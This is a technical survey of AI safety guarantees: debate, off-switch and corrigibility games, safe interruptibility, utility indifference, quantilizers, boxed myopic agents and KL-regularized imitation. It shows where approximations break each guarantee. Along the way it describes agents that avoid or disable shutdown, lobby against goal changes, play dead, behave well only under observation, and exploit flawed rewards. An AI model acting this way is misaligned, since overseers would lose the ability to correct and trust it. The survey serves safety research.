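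In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how this can happen, calling the problem obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater makes an argument with so many steps that nobody, including that debater, can find the mistake. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes, and the judge can check only single divisions. The dishonest debater splits the claim that it is prime into two: there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range, and none in the upper half. The honest debater can tell quickly that the number isn't prime, but to win must choose the half that contains a factor, then the correct half of that, and so on about 1,000 times. Choosing correctly every time would amount to factoring the number, for which there is no known fast method. An honest debater with limited computing power therefore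 almost certainly loses, even though one with unlimited computing power would win easily.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. It covers questions that a person could answer by following a known procedure, given enough time. One debater writes out the steps of the procedure, the other challenges a step, and the judge checks it. The honest debater only has to carry out the procedure, which takes polynomial time, and wins even against an opponent with exponentially more computing power. If the procedure involves uncertain human judgments, the number of judgments needed depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in them, not on the length of the procedure.

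This restores the guarantee, but only for a narrower class of questions. If an AI system reaches the answer through something like intuition, there may be no procedure a person could follow, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

In 2025, the same three researchers published the prover–estimator protocol, which is intended for arguments without such a procedure. A prover divides its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In the example, the estimator could give each half of the range a 50% chance of containing no factor. The original claim requires both halves to have none, so its probability is at most 50%. If the prover doesn't know where the factors are either, it can't reliably say which estimate is too low.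 The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the mistake, and only needs computing power comparable to the prover's.

The guarantee requires honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. An argument that needs all of 1,000 independent steps to be right isn't stable, because lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability that the conclusion is right to about 37%. An argument that needs only most of 1,000 independent measurements to be right would hardly be affected. It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments.

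Both protocols have a computationally feasible honest strategy, which a no-regret guarantee needs. Suppose this strategy wins at least 95% of debates against any opponent within the assumed limits. If a learner's regret is measured against a set of strategies that includes the honest one, and its average regret is 0.01, it will win at least 94% of debates on average. But if the learner can't represent the honest strategy, low regret gives no bound on how often the judge reaches the right answer.

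### Agents that must predict one another

Players can also approach a Nash equilibrium by predicting one another's play. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium if each chooses the best reply to its predictions and initially assigns positive probability to the others' true strategies. Game theorists call the second condition a grain of truth.

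AIXI's model class can't contain the other player when that player is also AIXI, because no hypothesis in the class can compute AIXI's actions. Adding AIXI to the class creates a new agent that predicts with the larger class, and the larger class may not contain this new agent.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a solution in 2016 using reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions about what a program will probably output, even one that consults the same oracle. Suppose two agents play matching pennies, where one wins if their coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each could compute the other's choice exactly, both would win, which is impossible. When an agent's opponent is equally likely to choose heads or tails, the oracle may answer at random. Each agent then chooses heads half the time, so the oracle's answers are consistent.

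Leike and his co-authors built a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs over the class itself. They proved that agents using Thompson sampling converge to approximate Nash equilibria in unknown computable environments, while agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward may not. The solution is limit-computable but not tractable. Computing the oracle can't be easy in general, because its answers contain an equilibrium of any finite game the agents play.

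Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended this work in 2025. They showed that Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game and have beliefs over the class converge in Kalai and Lehrer's sense without Thompson sampling. This removes one source of dangerous exploration, but only in known games.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles for agents that also predict their own actions. These agents treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In Chicken, an agent that believes the other driver will match its choice expects 6 from swerving and 0 from going straight. Two copies would therefore both swerve and never crash. This outcome is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a correlated equilibrium, because either driver could get 7 by going straight while the other swerves. The agents don't need to be certain that their choices will match,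 since swerving is better whenever the probability of a match is above 5/11, or about 45%.

A guarantee proved for Nash equilibrium may fail for such agents, because cooperation between similar agents isn't always desirable. In a debate where the scores sum to zero, two copies of an agent gain nothing by cooperating. But if both debaters got a bonus for finishing early, each copy might drop its objections because it expected the other to do the same.

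The paper proves that agents with a grain of truth converge to what it calls subjective embedded equilibria, in which each agent's policy is approximately the best reply to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, the two drivers who always swerve never find out whether the other would have gone straight too.

Any limit on computing power brings back the grain of truth problem. Suppose an agent considers only hypotheses that run within $t$ steps. It has to run many of them to choose one action, which takes far more than $t$ steps, so an identical copy of the agent is outside its model class. Raising $t$ does not help, because it also slows the copy. A tractable agent therefore needs either a model class that includes fast approximate descriptions of agents like itself, with a bound on their errors, or a guarantee like the no-regret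 bound, which holds whatever the other players do.

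## Checking guarantees of deference and shutdown

The off-switch game is a two-player game that takes a few lines of arithmetic to solve. Its main theorem is that a robot with certain beliefs will let a person switch it off. The hard part for a real robot is forming those beliefs, so the game is a good place to check how errors in beliefs affect a safety property.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

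*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options. It can carry out an action at once, bypassing its supervisor. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the supervisor to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever the supervisor wants, but only the supervisor knows the action's value, $U$.

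A rational supervisor allows the action exactly when $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth the average of $\max(U,0)$. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\big\}$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth $20p-10$ and waiting is worth $10p$. At $p=0.6$, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6, so the robot waits. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain that the action is good, and at $p=0.99$ it is only 0.1.

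If the supervisor makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, waiting is worth $10p-0.5$, and the robot stops waiting once $p$ exceeds 0.95. Not waiting can be the right thing to do. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

But suppose the exact posterior is 0.90 and an approximation gives 0.97. With the exact figure, waiting is worth 8.5 and acting 8, so the robot should wait. With the approximate figure, the robot calculates 9.2 for waiting and 9.4 for acting, so it acts. Its goal is the same, and the mistake lowers its expected return by only 0.5, but the chance that a harmful action goes ahead rises from 0.5% to 10%.

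Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a supervisor who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and allows an action worth $U$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$. If the robot's belief about $U$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their condition for waiting simplifies to

$$\sigma^2>2\beta|\mu|$$

The two correlated quantities from the discussion of variational inference show how much this matters. Suppose one of them is the action's value, with a mean of 1. Its standard deviation was 1 in the exact posterior but only 0.31 in the mean-field approximation. With the exact posterior, the robot waits for any supervisor whose error rate on an action worth 1 is below 12%. With the approximation, that error rate must be below about one in 800 million.

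Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the exact posterior, and that extra uncertainty does more damage when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Mistakes in the robot's model

A robot can also update its beliefs perfectly and still be wrong if its programmers gave it a faulty model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a series of games. In a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, now usually called an assistance game, a robot helps a person whose goals it has to learn.

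In Carey's basic game, a safe route is worth 1, and a risky route is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the code makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty robot then takes the risky route whatever the person tells it, because it calculates that the route is always worth at least 2. The robot is faulty and the risky route is bad in 5% of cases. This reduces the expected payoff by 2.5, which is more than the person can gain from the other cases.

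Carey then tries several remedies.

| Change to the game | What the robot does | Can the person come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Add an off switch that the robot may ignore | Ignores it if faulty | No |
| Hard-code obedience to the switch | Shuts down when told | Yes, by 0.9 on average |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the place where the switch works | Avoids it if faulty | No |
| Also give a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down whether faulty or not | No |
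| Instead pay what the robot would otherwise have expected, when avoiding the switch costs it slightly | Shuts down when told | Yes |
| The same, when avoiding the switch gains it slightly | Avoids the switch | No |

The last two rows differ only in the sign of a small number, which is expected when a guarantee depends on an exact equality.

Testing the robot first may not reveal the fault. One proposed safeguard makes the robot follow orders for a trial period, then lets it act for itself only if it predicted the orders accurately. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it records both under one name. It predicts every order correctly and passes the trial, then takes the bad action forever.

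Carey's point applies directly to tractable agents. A robot is sure to defer only if it is uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning about every possible world and set of values is intractable. A real robot has to use approximations, any of which might exclude the true world or values. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the robot is faulty. But as the table shows, the module helps only if the rest of the robot has no reason to bypass it.

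### More rounds, worse judges and costly questions

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) keep the robot's model correct but relax other assumptions of the off-switch game.

One is that the game has a single round. Suppose a cooking robot has 30 evenings of work ahead, and people can answer its suggestions only with "yes" or "switch off". It suggests fish soup, and someone answers "switch off". The robot learns that fish soup is a bad idea, but it stays on without cooking anything, because another dish might be welcome on one of the 29 evenings left. Adding the answer "not that" solves the problem, because a rational person would then choose "switch off" only if no dish were worth cooking.

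People also misjudge long plans more often than single steps. If their error rate rises from 5% to 20%, the robot with an action worth +10 or −10 stops waiting at $p=0.8$ instead of 0.95. Asking about one small step at a time keeps the error rate low but takes up people's time. If each question lowers the payoff by 1 and the error rate is 5%, the robot stops asking at $p=0.85$.

Freedman and Gleave argue that these failures may be mild, since a robot that won't switch off usually still avoids what people objected to. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Whether partial corrigibility is good enough depends on why somebody wanted the robot off. The cooking robot does little harm by staying on if the person objected to the soup, but staying on is dangerous if the person smelled gas and the robot's model doesn't include gas leaks.

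### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original theorem also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a robot has written code to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the robot knows which type of code it has written. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

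| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks first, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. The pair can get 1.75 if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, because the person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern. So even when both are perfectly rational and want the same thing, the robot sometimes acts without asking.

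If the robot could tell the person which type of code it had, it could always ask, and the average would rise to 2. But smaller improvements in information or communication can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the robot's best policy is to ask about only one of the two types of code. Garber and colleagues also found cases where letting the robot send more messages makes it defer less.

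Here even the ideal agent lacks the property, so an approximation cannot preserve it. Anyone using the original theorem should first check that the robot has no relevant information that the person lacks.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two designs that don't depend on the agent being unsure. One makes the agent indifferent to shutdown, and the other makes it behave as if shutdown were certain not to happen.

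In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) ask whether interrupting a learning agent changes what it learns. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone stops the robot outside and carries it in, so it gets 0. The robot might learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

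Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$ for every action $a$ in every state $s$. After each step, they move the latest entry towards a target, which consists of the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of what comes next:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning computes its target from the best action available in the next state $s'$, while Sarsa uses the action that actually follows. If an interruption forces the robot to take the action "stop", and we ignore discounting, Q-learning values going outside at 1 even on rainy days, because fetching a box is still the best action there. Sarsa values it at the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5, so the robot stays indoors, which is worth 0.6. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by replacing the forced action in its target with one drawn from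 the robot's own policy.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa both approach the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again. This holds even if the robot's early estimates are badly wrong. But the proof assumes that the robot can always get from any state to any other, with no traps, and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. To allow this exploration, the stop button must sometimes fail. On one schedule that satisfies the theorem, it fails 10% of the time on the hundredth visit to a state and 1% of the time on the ten-thousandth.

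The proof also assumes that the agent keeps a table with a separate estimate for every state and action. If an agent shares one estimate among several similar states, the estimate depends on how often the agent visits each of them. Interruptions change those frequencies, so they could bias the estimate again.

Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an uncomputable agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment. AIXI itself is a poor candidate for this extension because it may never learn to act optimally.

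Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the Q-learning result from interruptions to any change that people or accidents make to an agent's actions. In one of their experiments, an agent could disable its off switch. In another, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but drinking made its later actions unreliable.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
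|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Repaired Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

An agent that ignores interruptions also ignores damage to itself, unless its designers treat the two differently. A third experiment had a more worrying result. A supervisor simulated each agent before letting it do a real task, and stopped the task if the agent exploited a flaw in the simulation. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies, which search for the policy with the highest total reward, learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the same flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor caught it.

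### Compensating an agent for a change of goals

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, designs a safety layer that lets people upload new goals to an agent, including the goal of switching itself off. When they do, the agent gets a one-off reward equal to the value it expected under the old goals minus the value it expects under the new ones.

For example, a factory agent earns 20 per step by making petrol cars, for a total of 60 over three steps. After the first step, people upload new goals under which it can earn at most 10 per step, by making electric cars. The payment covers the difference over the last two steps, 40 − 20 = 20, so the total is 20 + 10 + 20 + 10, still 60. In Holtman's simulations, an agent without the payment made fewer cars so that it could lobby people to delay the change. With the payment, the agent never lobbied.

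Holtman proves that an agent with this layer always acts as if its current goals would never change. If a shielding condition on the input terminal holds, the agent is also indifferent to who controls the terminal.

This is another exact equality, and it can fail if the payment and the agent's planner use different values. Suppose the payment uses an estimate of 41 for the remaining value under the old goals, but the planner uses the correct figure of 40. The agent then gains 1 from the change and has a reason to bring it about. If both use 41, the errors cancel and the agent remains indifferent. This helps to explain Holtman's result that a learning agent can have the property from the moment people switch it on, since the property depends on whether values inside the agent match and doesn't require its model of the world to be accurate. An engineer should check that the planner and the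 payment use the same values, which may not be true if each draws its own random samples.

Even exact payments have side effects. Just before the switch from petrol to electric cars, one simulated agent stopped production to build new petrol-car machinery, which it never used. In another simulation, people would attack the factory if it kept making petrol cars after the switch. The payment included the value of that hypothetical future, so for some levels of lobbying power the agent lobbied to delay the attack. The agent may also dismantle the input terminal for spare parts. This resembles Carey's case, in which avoiding the switch brings a small gain.

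### A bound for learned values and imperfect plans

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards deference directly. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, with the heaviest weight on the first:

1. waiting for approval
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible side effects
5. doing its task

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can compensate for a violation. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this agent waits even if it is 99.9% sure that its action is good.

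For a single round, Nayebi proves a bound with an explicit tolerance for error:

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le\Big(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\Big)\big(\varepsilon_{\text{control}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big)$$

The agent commits a violation if it fails to wait, tells a lie or causes an irreversible side effect. $\varepsilon_{\text{control}}$ is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in its learned total score over all possible histories. The margins $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ come from the weights.

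Suppose the weights are 50, 30, 20, 10 and 1, the task score lies between −1 and 1, and any irreversible side effect lowers the fourth score by at least 0.5. Failing to wait lowers the first score from 1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 100. Lying and the other scores could recover at most 52 of this, so the first margin is 48. The other two margins are 28 and 3, and the reciprocals of all three sum to about 0.39. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of a violation is at most 2%.

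This guarantee can be checked, but it requires extremely accurate scores. The error of 0.01 applies to the weighted total. If each of the five scores is accurate to within 0.01, the total could be wrong by 1.11, and the bound rises above 100%. To get the bound down to 1% with perfect planning, every score would have to be accurate to within about 0.00006 in every possible history. Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't help, because the errors would grow as fast as the margins.

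Nayebi also extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create other agents, with each score learned to a given mean-squared error. Nayebi considers the remaining problem an ordinary machine-learning one: getting data that cover the situations the agent will meet. The guarantee that people benefit from the agent also assumes that switching it off is not harmful on average and that the supervisor always presses the switch when the action would be worse than shutdown.

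If an attacker can modify the agent, no algorithm can determine in general whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi shows that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can check for violations over a limited number of steps.

### Which changes preserve willingness to shut down

An agent that shuts down reliably in one environment may be deployed in a slightly different one. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study when the agent will still shut down reliably after such a change. They treat certain states as safe, such as those in which the agent is off, and assume that the agent can't leave them.

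Their first theorem concerns agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward. Suppose that in the original environment, every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in at most $N$ steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches one in at most $N+1$ steps on average. Two states are similar if every action gives similar rewards in both and leads to similar states with similar probabilities. The new environment can therefore have slightly different rewards and probabilities, or two nearly identical states where the original has one.

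The theorem also requires that no unsafe state in the new environment closely resemble a safe one. To show what happens without this condition, Gunter and colleagues replace the route to the off state with a route to a dormant state, where the agent gets a tiny reward and has a tiny chance of waking up at each step. If that chance is 0.001, the agent stays dormant for an average of 1,000 steps and then resumes its activities. Making the reward and the chance smaller brings the new environment as close to the original as one likes, yet nearly optimal agents never shut down.

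Programmers often approximate a model by merging states that behave almost alike, which here would merge the dormant state with the off state. A test on the simplified model would then count an agent that plays dead as having shut down.

The second theorem concerns a fixed policy, such as a trained language model, whose outputs change only gradually as its internal representation of the input changes. A small enough change in the environment can lower its probability of shutting down only slightly, and the limit on that drop depends on how long the agent usually takes to shut down. Suppose there is one safe state, and the chance that the agent is still running eventually shrinks by 10% per step. The probability of shutting down then falls by at most 110 times the size of the change, so a change of 0.0001 lowers it by at most 1.1 percentage points. If the chance shrinks by only 1% per step,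 the factor is 10,100, and after the same change the theorem may no longer guarantee any chance of shutdown.

Both theorems cover only whether the agent eventually shuts down, so it may resist before then. Even an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down at each step would qualify. Gunter and colleagues add that the second bound becomes harder to use as language models improve. A more capable model is better at distinguishing a test from real use, so its internal representations of the two are further apart, and the bound allows a larger drop in safety from testing to real use.

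## Checking guarantees of caution and imitation

Designers can also limit harm by keeping an agent close to behaviour that people already trust, or by having it assume the worst about anything new. Neither method requires the agent to treat its off switch specially, but both require good estimates of the probability of rare events, such as a trusted person doing something disastrous. Approximations are often least accurate for these events.

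### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer chooses randomly among good actions instead of searching for the best one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and is indifferent to whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would look for the most profitable plan. A quantilizer starts with the plans that trusted traders might make, ranks them by expected profit and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

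If the traders choose plan $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most $D(a)/q$. Its expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times theirs. If the traders cause a crash one time in a million and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer causes a crash at most one time in 10,000.

This proof still holds when the agent approximates by sampling. Suppose the agent asks the traders for 100 plans and takes the one with the highest estimated profit. The chance that any of the 100 would cause a crash is at most 100 in a million, which is the same bound as before. This bound holds however bad the profit estimates are, so the optimizer's curse can't raise the risk above it.

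*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from. In practice, the agent would probably learn one by imitating people. If its copy of the traders gives crashes a probability of one in 10,000, the bound becomes one in 100. The copy's error is less than 0.0001, but the quantilizer multiplies it by 100. To check the guarantee, we need a number $c$ such that the copy never gives a harmful plan more than $c$ times its true probability. The bound is then $c/q$ times the traders' risk, with $c$ equal to 100 in this example.

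*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's theorem for an agent whose reward leaves out some harm. If the trusted policy's average hidden harm is at most $k$, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average visible reward minus $k/q$. Suppose the trusted policy's visible rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| $q$ | Guaranteed performance, $k=0.005$ | The same, if a learned copy has $k=0.05$ |
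|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0.495 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | −4.005 |

A $q$ of 0.1 is the best choice with the true policy. If the copy is used instead, a $q$ of 0.1 guarantees no more than imitation does, and a $q$ of 0.01 guarantees almost nothing.

Carey also shows that the guarantee fails if actions can have unlimited hidden benefits. Suppose half the trusted actions have a hidden value of +10 and the other half have −10. The average hidden harm is zero, but the actions with the higher visible reward might be the ones with a hidden value of −10.

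Another shortcut is to quantilize each action separately instead of whole plans, but the $1/q$ factors in the bound on harm then multiply across steps. With a $q$ of 0.5 and 20 steps, the bound rises by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers were neural networks that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and they beat the reward maximizers on all three tasks. Imitating the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations worked much better than plain imitation for the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other two tasks. One of those, video pinball, was the only task that met the theorem's conditions. Carey points out that the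 theorem didn't strictly cover the networks, because they were trained only on samples of the base policy and only approximated the quantilizer.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects on more practical grounds that optimizing less hard restricts an agent's planning everywhere and so reduces its performance too much to be worthwhile.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

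Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an ideal agent that avoids causing events that have never happened before. The agent selects its most probable world models, in order, until their total posterior probability exceeds $\beta$. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. If that reward is zero for every policy, it lets a mentor choose. It also defers to the mentor at other times, with a probability that depends on how much better the mentor might do.

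Let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $E$ be an event that has not happened yet, such as a chemical leak. Let $\mu_E$ be a world that is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, both worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If $\mu_E$ is among the models the agent considers, any plan that immediately causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will choose something else or call the mentor.

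Cohen and Hutter prove a bound that simplifies to

$$\Pr(\text{the agent ever causes } E \text{ before the mentor does})\le\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$. Suppose the true world takes 20 bits to describe and detecting the leak takes another 10. Then $w(\mu_E)$ is $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion. To keep the risk below 1%, the agent has to consider models that cover all but about one part in 100 billion of its posterior. If it first watches the mentor long enough to become nearly certain of everything except what follows a leak, the 20 bits stop mattering. The 10 bits remain, and the agent still has to cover all but about one part in 100,000.

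The guarantee therefore requires the model class to contain the true world and also, unusually, the version of that world with the extra rule about $E$. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model within certain limits on running time and memory, and by limiting the guarantee to events that a program can detect comfortably within those limits. The designers don't have to know what the events are.

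An ordinary approximation can easily remove $\mu_E$. A cap on program length can exclude it, just as such a cap can exclude a hypothesis that predicts punishment for leaving a safe policy. Variational inference is worse, because dropping a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion adds only about a billionth to the divergence. An engineer could measure a negligible approximation error even though the approximation had removed the agent's whole reason for caution. Any error from considering too few models is in the dangerous direction, because removing models can raise the minimum but cannot lower it.

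The ideal agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and it calls on the mentor less and less often. The protection against a particular event ends once the mentor has caused that event. Cohen and Hutter hope that tractable versions will keep these properties, but they give no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent. Ebtekar and Cohen later designed an agent with a similar aim.

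### A box and a short horizon

In 2020, Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter published a different approach called BoMAI, short for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". A human operator sits with the agent's computer in a sealed room, reads its output and types in rewards. Opening the door ends the episode. The agent tries to maximize reward in the current episode only, so nothing it causes outside the room can increase that reward.

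The box and the short horizon are part of the architecture, and they work whether or not the agent is intelligent. But the agent also has to believe that the outside world can't affect its reward. Suppose that in one of its models the reward is the number the operator types, and in another it is the number in the computer's memory a day later. Normally the two numbers are the same. An agent that believed the second model would have a reason to persuade the operator to go out and change the stored number.

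Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter deal with this by giving less prior weight to models that use more memory. They assume that accurately modelling events outside the room takes more memory than modelling only those inside it. If the penalty is strong enough, then with probability close to 1 the agent's most probable model eventually becomes one of the harmless ones. This part of the safety argument relies on inference in the limit, and the theorem doesn't bound how long it takes.

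A runnable version could have the same room and horizon, but not the same assurance about its beliefs, because nobody has shown that training a neural network favours models with low memory use in the required way. Many learning algorithms also take the shortcut of estimating future reward with a learned value function. If that function carried value across the end of an episode, the agent would no longer be myopic.

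Some evidence suggests that short horizons help trained systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports a 2025 result by Farquhar and others, who trained language-model agents without updates from outcomes beyond a short horizon and used approval of each step as feedback instead. This avoided forms of cheating that take several steps to succeed, for example in a programming task where the agent writes its own tests. The result concerns what training rewards, so it doesn't test BoMAI's claim about beliefs.

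### Staying close to a learned imitator

Companies usually train language models to imitate text first and then use reinforcement learning to increase some reward. To keep the second stage from changing the model's behavior too much, they penalize the KL divergence of the new policy from the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what this penalty protects against.

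Even with a perfectly trusted policy, a KL limit is weaker than a quantilizer's limit on probability ratios. Suppose the trusted policy causes a disaster one time in a million. A policy within 1 nat of it (the unit for natural logarithms) can cause one up to about 9.5% of the time. A quantilizer with a $q$ of 0.37 is also within 1 nat, but its risk is at most 2.7 in a million. A finite KL limit does ensure that the new policy never does anything the trusted policy never does.

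A learned imitator removes that assurance. Suppose the demonstrator, the person it copies, never takes a certain action, while the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of the demonstrator from the imitator is only 0.01, so the imitator appears to be a close match. Yet a new policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the demonstrator. The guarantee for a Bayesian imitator is in the wrong direction, because it ensures that the imitator never gives an action much less probability than the demonstrator does, but allows it to give much more.

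The main theorem shows how an agent can exploit this. For every model of the demonstrator, the ideal imitator also considers one that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and maximizes reward from then on. The same construction protects the pessimistic agent, which acts on its worst model and so becomes careful when an extra model predicts disaster. The imitator averages its models instead, so the extra one gives reward-seeking behaviour a small but positive probability. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, an agent can switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking after the event, and its total divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life will be about 30 bits, or 21 nats.

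More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers who want a base policy for a goal-directed agent shouldn't try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model close to the state of the art at the time. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The agent's total divergence was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. It used most of this early on to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything, after which continuing the silence added very little divergence. With 20 nats, it also switched from double to single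 line spacing to fit in more replies.

A second language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rated the original Mixtral teacher better than the trained one in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20. For the divergence from real people to be as low as 10 nats, a human teacher would have to be this silent in about one conversation in 22,000 (roughly $e^{10}$), which Cohen and colleagues think is implausible.

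The experiment shows that an agent can steer a good imitator into simple behaviour that the people it imitates would avoid. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to optimality. In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, so a low divergence per word does not prevent this behaviour.

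The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. As long as the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never overestimates an action's probability, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. The same property would make the imitator a good base for a quantilizer, since $c$ would be 1.

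This imitator is as intractable as the Bayesian one. A group of separately trained networks is an obvious substitute, but if they all estimate the probability of a disaster at one in 10,000 when it is really one in a million, the minimum of their estimates is still one in 10,000. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend using such a group where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

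### Harm bounds from a posterior

One can leave the agent itself unrestricted and add a guardrail that estimates the harm from each proposed action and blocks the dangerous ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare estimating the harm to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The highest of the members' estimates is at least as high as the correct member's, whereas the average could be far too low.

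They prove that a cautious theory, the one with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, eventually gives a valid bound on harm. The proof assumes that observations are independent and come from one fixed source, and that the prior gives the true theory positive probability. It doesn't determine how much data is needed.

A different argument works at all times and doesn't need independent data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. So the highest harm estimate among theories at or above that level is a valid bound. If the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.01, the bound uses every theory with a posterior of at least 0.001.

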